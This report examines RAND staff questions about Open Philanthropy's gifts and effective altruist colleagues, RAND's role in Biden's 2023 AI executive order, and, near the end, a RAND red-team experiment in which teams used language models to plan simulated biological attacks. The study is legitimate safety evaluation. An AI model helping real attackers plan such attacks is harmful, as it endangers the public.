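# The RAND staff meeting over Open Philanthropy funding and effective altruism

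## What tied RAND to Open Philanthropy and effective altruism?

In December 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that employees of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had questioned their chief executive, Jason Matheny, at an all-staff meeting. They asked about grants from Open Philanthropy, a large donor organisation, and about AI policy colleagues with links to the effective altruism movement. Matheny defended the work. The exchange drew notice in Washington because RAND had also played a part in the executive order on AI that President Biden signed that October.

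RAND is a nonprofit that began after the Second World War by providing analysis to the US Air Force and now also studies health, education and many other subjects. In his 2023 interview *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, Jordan Schneider put its staff at nearly 2,000 and its annual revenue at over $350 million. Most of that money comes from federal agencies, which pay for particular studies. Matheny said of RAND's sponsors, "They own the question. We own the results." He said that about a third of the time, RAND persuades the sponsor that a different question would serve it better.

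Most of the money Open Philanthropy gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy investigates causes and recommends grants. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of them, so the same grant often appears under both organizations' names. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy chooses causes in a similar way. It considers how many people a problem affects and how deeply, how little attention other donors pay to it, and how likely a donor's money is to help. Part of the movement concludes from this kind of reasoning that catastrophic risks should come first, such as the risk that someone starts a pandemic with AI's help. A catastrophe could harm so many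 people that even a small chance of one matters a great deal, and few philanthropists had taken up the dangers of AI when these donors began. They fund policy work because governments can do things that charities can't, such as requiring companies to report on their most powerful models. The argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can estimate from past frequencies, so a sceptic can accept this way of choosing causes and still disagree that catastrophic risks should come first.

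### Jason Matheny's career

Matheny worked on global health, farm animals and human survival before effective altruism had its name and made them its main causes. He spent six months in India evaluating an HIV prevention project, and founded New Harvest, a charity that supports research on growing meat from cells. He was also director of research at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied threats to human survival, and in 2007 he published "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

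His government career began in 2009 at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He started as a programme manager, running a forecasting project among others, and rose to director. In June 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, posted his talk "Effective altruism in government" online. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. He then became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy funded CSET and, as Schneider put it to him, gave him a lot of latitude in its early years.

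From March 2021 to June 2022, Matheny held senior technology and national security posts in the Biden White House, at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He took over at RAND on July 5, 2022. His background was not unusual for the head of a national security research organisation, but Open Philanthropy had already backed one institution while he led it, and it made its first large gift to RAND nine months after he arrived.

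Matheny also had a tie to Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic set up a body of five people with no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to elect a growing share of the board, rising to a majority within four years. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists Matheny among the first trustees, along with Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. Matheny left in December 2023, the month of Politico's article. A LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, quotes the company's explanation that he stepped down "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. However, he was a trustee when Biden signed the executive order, which imposed reporting requirements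 on developers of the largest models.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, often comes up in the same discussions. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile that draws on the foundation's tax filings, lists $11.84 million for Horizon, $17.89 million for CSET and $10.5 million for RAND. Matheny has led both CSET and RAND. Horizon's connection to RAND in these figures is their shared donor. RAND's own Technology and Security Policy Fellowship is a separate programme.

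### The gifts

Open Philanthropy had paid for RAND research long before Matheny's time. In 2014 Vermont's legislature ordered a report on the consequences of legalising marijuana but set aside no money for it. State officials found $20,000, but RAND researcher Beau Kilmer thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains why Good Ventures gave $103,000 to make up the difference. The public page names the researcher, the topics the law required and the deadline of January 15, 2015, and remarks that RAND's rates seemed fairly high.

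The gifts that began in 2023 were much larger. Unlike the earlier ones, they were also discretionary, so Matheny himself could decide how to spend them.

| Date | Amount | How Matheny allocated the money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The training programme, the research fund, the Pardee RAND Graduate School and a new centre for China studies |
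| Probably 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity research and the training of biosecurity specialists |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund |
| Probably July 2024 | $5 million | Several "emerging technology initiatives" |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The training programme, the research fund, the graduate school and the China centre |

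The April 2023 entry is based on Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and the October entry on Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The dates and uses for April 2024 and May 2025 come from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The $5 million gift appears in Open Philanthropy's list of grants. It was probably made in July 2024, because descriptions of other gifts, including Open Philanthropy's description of the $6 million gift, mention "July 2024 support." The six gifts for emerging technology and AI total $32 million, and biosecurity funding brings the total to $46 million.

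Discussions of the 2023 money often leave out the biosecurity gift, because Open Philanthropy files it under pandemic preparedness and a different staff member recommended it. Its date has to be inferred from tax filings. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of those filings, shows four payments from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023: $10.5 million, $10 million, $5.5 million and about $0.7 million. Two of them match the AI gifts exactly. The $10 million payment was probably a first instalment on the biosecurity gift, though the filings list all four payments only as general support.

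Other donors with similar concerns have also funded RAND's work. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* records $1 million in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to work on AI risk. The Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. RAND's partner is METR, a nonprofit that specialises in such tests. According to RAND's *Canary*, the aim is to find risks before companies release new systems. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share of the money at about $17 million, which leaves some $21 million for the rest of the collaboration.

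Coefficient Giving remains on RAND's donor list, which RAND last updated in October 2026. The list covers fiscal 2025 and places a gift that Coefficient Giving recommended under "unrestricted gifts" of at least $100,000, but it doesn't include the exact amount.

### What discretion allows

Matheny said that in an ordinary contract the sponsor owns the question. A discretionary gift lets the chief executive choose it, so he can open a research centre before any agency has asked for one, hire people whose salaries no contract would cover, and pay for a study that no client wants. Matheny told Schneider that RAND had less of this freedom than in its early years as a share of its budget, but as much or more in absolute terms. He credited foundations and ambitious projects for clients such as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

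His example was the technology fellowship. Fellows decide how to spend about 80 percent of their time and give the other 20 percent to analysis for policymakers, which can bring them into contact with an assistant secretary of defense or of state. This arrangement gives a donor little say over what a fellow writes, but it puts more people to work on the donor's subject, close to the officials who make decisions about it. In the same interview, Matheny cited the saying "personnel is policy" and called hiring and promotion among the most important decisions an organisation makes. He said some of RAND's interview panels ask candidates about compassion towards future generations, particularly for roles that deal with long-term issues. Any effective altruist would find that question familiar, but people outside the movement could ask it too.

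Open Philanthropy was backing Matheny himself. It wrote that it made the first gift because it had "been impressed with Matheny’s past work on technology and security" and because RAND was in a good position to use the money. It did not need to tell him what to study, since their interests had overlapped for years. A donor that issues no instructions cannot easily dictate findings, and RAND maintains that its research is free of ideological bias whoever pays. But employees who wonder why one field is growing have no contract to consult, as they would for the Vermont study, and must rely on their chief executive's account of his own choices. The money also came in several gifts over about two years, so the donor could see how he had used one before deciding on the next.

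### A small share of RAND, perhaps a large share of its AI work

The two AI gifts of 2023 total $16 million, or 4.6 percent of $350 million. If the whole biosecurity gift also belongs to that year, the total is $30 million, or nearly 9 percent.

The AI gifts, which totaled $16 million, were under 5 percent of RAND's annual revenue, though the exact share depends on which accounts one uses. InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation* gives RAND's own total for fiscal 2022 as $356.2 million. The tax return that ProPublica hosts lists $399.1 million for that year and $467.2 million for the next, which Cause IQ identifies as the twelve months to September 2023. RAND's own figure for 2022 is probably lower because RAND subtracts what it passes on to subcontractors. The gifts equal 3.4 percent of the $467.2 million, but only the April gift fell in that fiscal year, since the next one began in October.

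In fiscal 2025 RAND had net revenue of $469.7 million, according to its *How We're Funded*. Federal agencies supplied $334.2 million, or 71 percent. Contributions brought in $59.2 million and foundations $32.2 million, a combined $91.4 million, or 19 percent. That 19 percent includes money from the Gates Foundation, the Walton Family Foundation, Arnold Ventures and dozens of other donors, many of whom give for health or education, so it is not the share from effective altruist donors.

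These percentages don't show who pays for RAND's work on AI. RAND cannot spend money from a Medicare agency contract on a study of AI models, so the gifts matter most in the few fields where Matheny chose to spend them. RAND publishes its revenue by source and not by subject, so the AI share is unknown, but some invented numbers show how much difference it makes. If AI made up 5 percent of RAND's work in 2023, or about $17.5 million, the $16 million in gifts would have covered about nine tenths of it. If AI made up 20 percent, or $70 million, the gifts would have covered less than a quarter. Both results overstate the gifts' share for a single year, because RAND could spread the spending over several years and part of the money went to the graduate school and the China centre.

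The closest available figure for the AI share covers grants of every kind. In the filings that Grantable compiled, Good Ventures, one couple's foundation, gave $39.3 million of the $50 million in grants to RAND between 2020 and 2024, or 79 percent, all of it in 2023 and 2024. The total excludes federal contracts and gifts from individuals who file no such returns, so the percentage can't be used as the AI share.

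## What happened at the all-hands meeting, and what did RAND staff say?

The meeting came about two weeks after the first critical press coverage. On October 13, 2023, Bordelon wrote in Politico about AI policy advisers in Washington funded by Open Philanthropy and allied donors. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes the passage on RAND. Bordelon listed April's $5.5 million gift and another $10 million in May for biosecurity, which fits the payment in the tax filings. He added that Matheny could spend both as he chose, and called him "a luminary in the effective altruist community."

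On October 17, Fortune (2023) repeated Bordelon's report that more than a dozen AI fellows on donor-funded salaries were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three days later, Matsakis (2023) reported for the news site Semafor that several well-funded AI think tanks had recently appeared in Washington, most of them linked to effective altruism.

According to Bordelon's later report, RAND employees asked Matheny at the all-hands meeting about Open Philanthropy's money and about AI policy colleagues with ties to effective altruism, and he defended the work. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Matheny at "an October 2023 internal meeting" as saying that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important executive action, which he expected the White House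 to take the following week. Biden signed the executive order on Monday, October 30, so Matheny probably spoke in the week of October 23. The Examiner does not mention questions from employees, but this was very likely the same meeting. Open Philanthropy's $10.5 million gift also dates from October, but it is unclear whether the staff knew of it.

Effective altruism had become much more controversial by the time Bordelon's article on RAND appeared. In November, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The board's outside directors all had connections to the movement, and one of them, Tasha McCauley, was also an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND. Bordelon's article was published on December 16, according to a letter Senator Ted Cruz sent to Matheny on behalf of Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024).

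DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarises the article without mentioning the employees' questions, and so do the accounts by the technology news site VentureBeat and the opinion site Liberty Nation. Cruz cited the article for Matheny's remark about the executive order, and wrote that he had "openly admitted" RAND's help in drafting it. Matheny's words in the Examiner are weaker than that, since analysis can inform an order without anyone at RAND drafting it. He was also speaking to colleagues. None of these accounts explains how Bordelon learned of the meeting.

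They also don't show how many employees were worried. Even twenty questioners would have been only about 1 percent of a staff of nearly 2,000. Many more may have agreed with them but not wanted to challenge their chief executive in front of the whole organisation. Some of those who did ask may have had no objection and just wanted to hear his answer after reading the October articles.

### The colleagues with ties to effective altruism

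According to VentureBeat, Bordelon described Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, as "well-known effective altruists." They had worked together in the Biden White House before joining RAND. Liberty Nation reports that the Horizon Institute funded two AI fellows at RAND, and the Washington Examiner reports that Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

These ties vary considerably in strength. A Horizon fellow may have no connection to effective altruism beyond the source of their salary. Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that the host organisation directs their work. Some fellows have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic claims about AI. Counting every connected employee as a believer would therefore overestimate the number of believers.

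The ties were much closer in a RAND study on preventing the theft of model weights, the files of numbers that store what an AI model has learned. VentureBeat covered the study the day before Bordelon's article came out. After reading Bordelon, VentureBeat's reporter looked into the study's five authors, who included Matheny and Alstott, and concluded that all of them had strong connections to effective altruism. Philanthropic gifts, including Open Philanthropy's, had paid for the study. Matheny was also still a trustee of Anthropic, which has valuable weights of its own to protect.

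### Why the money could worry researchers

RAND's clients expect its findings to be the same whoever commissioned the study. RAND explains how it tries to earn that trust in a note to *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), testimony given to a Senate committee in March. It reviews the quality of its publications and names the funders of published research. It screens projects for conflicts of interest, trains its staff to avoid them and requires disclosure. It also has policies to protect researchers' intellectual independence.

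Most of these safeguards apply once there is a project to examine. A reviewer can catch a bad inference in a study of model theft, but quality review doesn't address whether RAND should have spent the money on racial bias in AI systems instead. DailyAI reports that critics of the gifts objected on these grounds, fearing that RAND's ties to effective altruism would draw its research away from problems such as bias and copyright infringement.

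RAND also influences policy through channels other than publications. It points out in the same note that testimony "is not a research publication," although its witnesses routinely draw on RAND research. Its promises to review publications and disclose who paid for them therefore don't cover everything an expert tells a committee or an official. The study of model weights did count as a publication, but one of its authors ran the organisation that had to review it, which could put a reviewer in an awkward position even if the study was excellent.

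Employees who don't work on AI, such as health researchers, also had a reason to care. They publish under RAND's name too, so they would also lose credibility if Congress came to see RAND as a donor's instrument. RAND has always taken money from sponsors with their own interests, beginning with the Air Force, so its staff know how to work for a client who hopes for a certain answer. They had less experience with a chief executive who shared a donor's priorities and could spend the donor's money on subjects he chose.

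Matheny understood that the choice of a question can look political. He told Schneider and Hauser (2023), in *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*, that some people objected when RAND merely asked what was happening to facts and evidence in policy debates. He also said he could not guess most of his colleagues' politics, and called this "a point of pride for RAND." But effective altruism isn't a political party, so the leaders of a scrupulously nonpartisan organisation can still share a view about which risks matter most.

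### Matheny's public case

Matheny had explained his priorities many times in 2023 before the staff questioned him. He gave his reasons for the work in testimony and interviews, but these are not a substitute for his answers at the meeting.

He mainly argued that AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with chosen properties, could let far more people cause mass destruction. In a February statement to the House Intelligence Committee, published by RAND (2023), he said new biological tools could let "a state, group, or individual" build viruses capable of killing many millions. He also said AI could produce new cyber weapons and disinformation on an unprecedented scale. He thought the government was badly placed to respond because private companies drove both technologies and employed most of the experts. Harmful projects were also hard to detect because they looked much like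 legitimate ones from the outside.

In March, Matheny repeated the warning about AI to the Senate committee and proposed eight actions. He asked it to consider a regulatory framework for AI and tracking the most powerful computing hardware, and to spend more on pandemic defence. In April, he told another Senate panel that AI-made cyber weapons and bioweapons without reliable defences were what "keeps me up at night" (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

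The February and March hearings came before Open Philanthropy's first large gift, and Matheny had held such views for years. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, but that such giving can still amplify the preferences of the wealthy.

Matheny did not mention effective altruism at the February or March hearings. He argued from national security, and some of his proposals addressed existing problems such as privacy and fake images. In an interview with the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, he said that AI, semiconductors and synthetic biology all had "enormous upside and also enormous risk." According to Nesta, a British innovation charity, he did not consider models like ChatGPT an existential risk at the time, but thought such tools could later help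 people make weapons.

He also made an economic argument. In the June hearing printed in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he compared AI with aviation and pharmaceuticals, where government safety standards had helped American firms win customers' trust. He warned that a serious accident could set AI back the way nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

Matheny based his view of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe partly on expert opinion. He told Schneider and Hauser that he had never seen AI researchers so united as when many of them signed a public statement in 2023 calling AI an extinction risk. He conceded that they disagreed about when the danger would arrive and what form it would take. Schneider objected that Matheny should know better than to defer to experts, because he had run a huge forecasting tournament at IARPA. Matheny replied that the tournament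 had shown that the average of many people's forecasts beat the deliberations of a small group of experts, not that expertise was useless.

This only partly answers Schneider, because Matheny's tournament could compare forecasts with what later happened, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. But Matheny's case did not depend on a precise forecast. He wanted measures that would help in many possible futures, such as safety testing, better security at laboratories and more care before developers release a model's code, since they cannot take it back. RAND has long done this kind of work, which it calls decision-making under deep uncertainty.

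His case for biosecurity had firmer evidence behind it. He said Covid had killed more than a million Americans and cost over $10 trillion, although it killed fewer than 1 percent of the people it infected. Some known pathogens kill as many as 99 percent. He complained that policymakers were tired of pandemics and still had not made the investments that would prevent the next one. That argument would persuade a donor looking for neglected problems. In the same interview, he said a lack of flexible funding was one obstacle to RAND's research on China, because agencies are reluctant to pay for work on questions that seem abstract.

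An employee could accept all of this and still worry about the balance of RAND's work. Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, "every other kind of risk pales into insignificance." Matheny never argued that RAND should neglect other risks, but his reasons for studying catastrophes do not settle how much attention RAND should give them.

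### The researchers who spoke publicly

Sella Nevo, RAND's main advocate in VentureBeat's coverage, had a stake in the matter. He directed RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and emerging technologies and is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, and he co-wrote the study on model weights. His profile on a community website said that he was "excited about almost anything EA-related." The "conspiratorial tone" of Bordelon's article frustrated him because he thought it implied that RAND had done something improper. He said that giving research to policymakers "is literally what we do."

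Nevo also said the personal ties were to be expected because, until recently, effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met some of them. If he is right, an employer who hired the most experienced candidates would end up with many who had such connections, without planning to.

Two other facts in VentureBeat's reporting complicate Nevo's account. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Defense Department, said that many officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles." RAND could have recruited from that group too. Nevo's account doesn't require a secret plan, but some of the overlap was deliberate. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the effective altruism movement, was openly telling its readers that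 securing advanced AI systems, Nevo's field, might be among the most valuable work they could do.

Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, was more critical of the ideas themselves. In December 2023 he argued in Barron's that philosophical disputes about AI were distracting policymakers. He meant both effective altruism and its rival, effective accelerationism, whose supporters want AI to develop as fast as possible. He told VentureBeat the next month that neither was "particularly helpful." He thought both rested on a small group's assumptions about the world, while AI was already causing real problems.

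Yet Posard defended his employer. He called diversity of thought RAND's "secret sauce" and said that anyone was welcome to try to push an ideological agenda there, "because it is not set up to do that." His own case partly supports this, since he was still speaking as a RAND researcher weeks after a national magazine published his criticism of a philosophy associated with his chief executive. But he is one person, and colleagues who feared for their careers would have been less likely to talk to a reporter. He also spoke about beliefs, not the gifts. Researchers with varied views can stop one another from slanting a study, but they don't decide which new centres the chief executive funds.

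In December 2023, RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday gave much the same defence as Nevo. According to DailyAI, he said that RAND carries out research on important topics and shares it with policymakers. He was answering questions about the executive order, and the quoted reply does not address the employees' concerns. When the Washington Examiner returned to Matheny's ties in April 2026, it asked RAND for a comment from him but printed none.

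## Did RAND write the executive order, and did the funding shape its advice?

According to Politico, RAND staff drafted text for part of the executive order. Several of RAND's proposals were weakened or dropped. It is harder to tell whether Open Philanthropy's gifts affected RAND's advice. Critics often treat these as one question, but a think tank can draft clauses for a policy that officials have already chosen, or suggest a policy and leave the drafting to officials. In either case, a donor may have made no difference.

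### Drafting and recommending

RAND's spokesperson told Politico that RAND had made initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions, according to Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee letter. Cruz thought the spokesperson was trying to minimise RAND's work. He cited Politico's report that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. DailyAI says RAND helped draft the final documents, but it was summarising Politico and names no other source. In March 2024 The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* said RAND had "heavily shaped" the order. An editor's note on the article could mean either that RAND drafted the order or that an earlier version had wrongly said so.

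RAND gave a narrower account in 2025. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND researchers had supplied expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. This is compatible with Politico's report, since supplying expertise on request can include drafting several pages of proposed text.

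An AI researcher quoted by Politico was more troubled by RAND's recommending provisions than by its drafting them. In the passage that Liberty Nation reproduces, the researcher said that RAND had become an "influence operation" by acting as "the initial recommender for key provisions" instead of just helping the administration carry out its own priorities. Cruz, by contrast, thought RAND was describing itself as a recommender to play down its work. Whoever first recommends a provision helps decide what officials consider. But most think tanks could be criticized on the same grounds, because recommending policies is their business. The charge is stronger if RAND had access that others lacked, or if officials did not know about a donor's interest in the advice.

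Nobody has shown that RAND wrote the whole order. Politico's claims, as Cruz reports them, centre on section 4, while the order's eight guiding principles also cover workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that a senior RAND official had given Congress. The official was Alstott, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. The table compares the proposals in Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) with section 4 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as printed in the Federal Register.

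| Alstott's proposal | Section 4 of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Operators report large clusters; cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Largely adopted |
| Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must protect them from theft | Developers report what protection they have | Reporting only |
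| Independent assessors examine these models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of their own safety tests | Reporting only |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour in which to share safety problems | No such provision | Omitted |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it must check their customers | A framework encourages checks; federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it | Partly adopted |
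| Sellers must screen DNA above a set length for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers screening but the order sets no length | Partly adopted |

The rules on computing clusters came closest to what Alstott wanted, but they covered fewer clusters. He suggested a threshold of 10,000 advanced chips. Biden set it at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which would have taken around 100,000 leading AI chips of 2023, each performing roughly 10^15 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need eleven or twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Biden also limited the customer checks to foreigners, extending an order on foreign users of American cloud services that Donald Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term.

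Reporting is a much lighter burden than the rules Alstott proposed for the models themselves. A company with poor security could comply by describing its security accurately. A company had to disclose alarming test results, including those from any tests of whether the model could copy itself or help people make biological weapons, but section 4 gave the government no power to stop the release. Alstott had compared the review he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The closest provision in section 4 instructed the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate or oversee models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction.

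Biden told the agencies that fund life-science research to require their grantees to buy DNA from sellers that followed the screening framework. This gave the DNA provisions some force, because most academic biologists depend on federal grants. A private company spending its own money could still buy from a seller that did no screening.

Cruz was therefore right that the order covers most of Alstott's subjects, but wrong that it captures all six recommendations. The order omits the safe harbour and turns the two proposals that would have constrained AI developers most into requirements to send the government information. A new order revoked Biden's on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after he signed it, according to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

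### Where the provisions came from

The number 10^26 is the best evidence that RAND originated part of the order. In June 2023, three months before Alstott testified, Matheny (2023) asked Congress in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* to make companies report large computing clusters and any training run above 10^26 operations. Biden's reporting rules are closer to this proposal than to Alstott's because Matheny also asked for reports. Since the order and Matheny's proposal share both the reporting requirement and the number, one probably influenced the other.

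But an official could have picked the same number without reading any testimony. Alstott described 10^26 operations as several times more than any existing AI system had needed, so that power of ten would have suited anyone who wanted to exempt every existing model and cover the next generation. Various scholars and AI companies had also supported a threshold based on computing power, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis. The order's second, lower threshold, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, appears in neither man's testimony.

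Nevo gave a different reason to doubt that RAND was the source. He told VentureBeat that the provisions on securing model weights were already in the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House, months before his team's study on securing weights came out. The text of the commitments in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks posed* supports this, since the companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights. They also promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information about risks, which is the closest anyone came to Alstott's safe harbour.

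Nevo's chronology rules out his own study as an influence on the commitments, but not RAND's earlier advice. A month before the White House announced the commitments on July 21, 2023, Matheny had publicly asked for security requirements in federal contracts to prevent the theft of large AI models. There is no evidence that he influenced the commitments, and the companies had their own commercial reasons to guard their weights.

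The same difficulty arises with the senators who heard Alstott. The transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) shows that they raised several of his themes before he spoke. The chair, Maggie Hassan, spoke of AI helping terrorists to develop unconventional weapons. Mitt Romney said he had heard suggestions that experts should test new models before release and that the government should track powerful chips. This suggests the ideas were already common in Washington. But both senators sat on the full committee, to which Matheny had proposed in March that AI hardware be tracked, so some of what they had heard may have come from RAND.

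RAND probably influenced the reporting rules, given their match with Matheny's June testimony and the drafts Politico described. The evidence that it invented them is much weaker. The White House also appears to have decided to issue an order without waiting for Alstott, since its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced in July that the administration was already developing one.

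### Did the money matter?

The case that the funding shaped RAND's advice rests on the overlap between what Open Philanthropy cared about, whom it paid and what RAND recommended. Of the $16 million in AI gifts from 2023, $10.5 million came in October, the month Biden signed the order. That money can have paid for little or none of the drafting, although RAND may have known it was coming. Only April's $5.5 million and whatever biosecurity money had arrived by October could have paid for more.

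If Open Philanthropy's money influenced the order, the most plausible route was biosecurity. Open Philanthropy helped fund Nevo's centre, whose early work included the screening of synthetic DNA, and Biden's order contains a long passage on such screening. Nevo told VentureBeat that neither he nor the centre was directly involved in the order or knew about it, but that their work "may have indirectly influenced" parts of it unrelated to security. He did not say which parts, and other biosecurity researchers had been calling for DNA screening for years.

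Matheny and Alstott, however, had worked on these risks in government long before the gifts. Alstott had managed research programmes covering AI and biosecurity at IARPA. Matheny's March testimony also came before the first large gift, which Open Philanthropy made partly because of his past work. One would expect this if Open Philanthropy had selected people who already shared its concerns.

Matheny's proposals became more specific after the gift. His June testimony included figures for chips, operations and parameters, which were all missing from his March testimony. The new money might have paid for the work behind those figures. But Congress was also becoming more interested in AI that spring, and a witness invited back to discuss the same subject would normally bring more detail.

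Paying a think tank to hire more people who already agree with the donor can still be harmful, because officials then hear the donor's view more often and get more help turning it into policy. Open Philanthropy could have affected the order in this way without asking RAND for anything. Measuring the effect would require knowing how much help RAND could have offered without the gifts. RAND might have found the staff time anyway, since it runs four research centres for the federal government and had experts whom officials already knew.

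Personal connections may have mattered as much as the gifts. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny had used a staff-exchange law to bring Benjamin Buchanan from CSET into the White House, where Buchanan helped develop AI policy. Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Even without Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, an official who wanted advice on AI and security could have called Matheny or Alstott, both former colleagues. But Open Philanthropy had also provided nearly all of CSET's funding, so its money had helped build this network before any of it reached RAND.

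Officials also had their own reasons to want information about powerful models. It is their job to worry about weapons and cyberattacks, and the companies held most of the relevant knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration, which had criticised Biden's AI safety efforts as overly burdensome, was about to turn towards oversight because of national security concerns. This shows that a government can come to want oversight of AI without any sympathy for effective altruism. However, the administration was responding to much more capable models, so its shift can't show what Biden's staff would have done in 2023.

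RAND's rules on review and disclosure don't cover drafts that its staff send to the White House, so they don't settle the question. Outsiders cannot see what those drafts contained or who paid for the staff time spent on them.

### The biological attack study

RAND's published work on AI and biological weapons is easier to judge. A donor worried about AI-assisted pandemics might have hoped for evidence that the danger already existed. Alstott had told senators that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics." RAND was running an experiment on almost exactly this point with the models of summer 2023. Its preliminary report, whose abstract appears in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, found that the models could produce concerning text but left the practical effect to future research. Biden signed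 the order before the final results came out in January 2024.

The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), describes how 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, played would-be attackers in teams of three. Each team received one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult intent on global catastrophe, and had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

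Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biological and operational scores using the geometric mean, which gives a low score to a plan that fails on either count. A plan that scored 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3 overall, compared with 5 under an ordinary average.

Teams with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, and teams with a language model scored 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance alone would often produce a gap at least that large (p = 0.64). The experts rated no plan satisfactory. A team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Three further teams with unusual mixes of skills included both the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring teams in the whole study, and the researchers credited the best team's result to its careful reading of scientific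 papers.

With only twelve teams in the main comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. One of the two models also refused many questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the study was too limited to be conclusive, and the researchers wanted larger tests and continued monitoring. Models have improved greatly since then, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tightened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

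The result is still hard to reconcile with Alstott's testimony. His sentence is defensible if "assisting" means helping in any way, but a search engine also assists an attacker in that sense. He was asking senators for new rules on AI, so it mattered how much AI helped beyond the information already online. RAND's experiment detected no such extra help with planning. It did not test laboratory work, although Alstott had said models could help with the "implementation" of attacks as well as their design. His warning about future models was easier to defend than his claim about existing ones.

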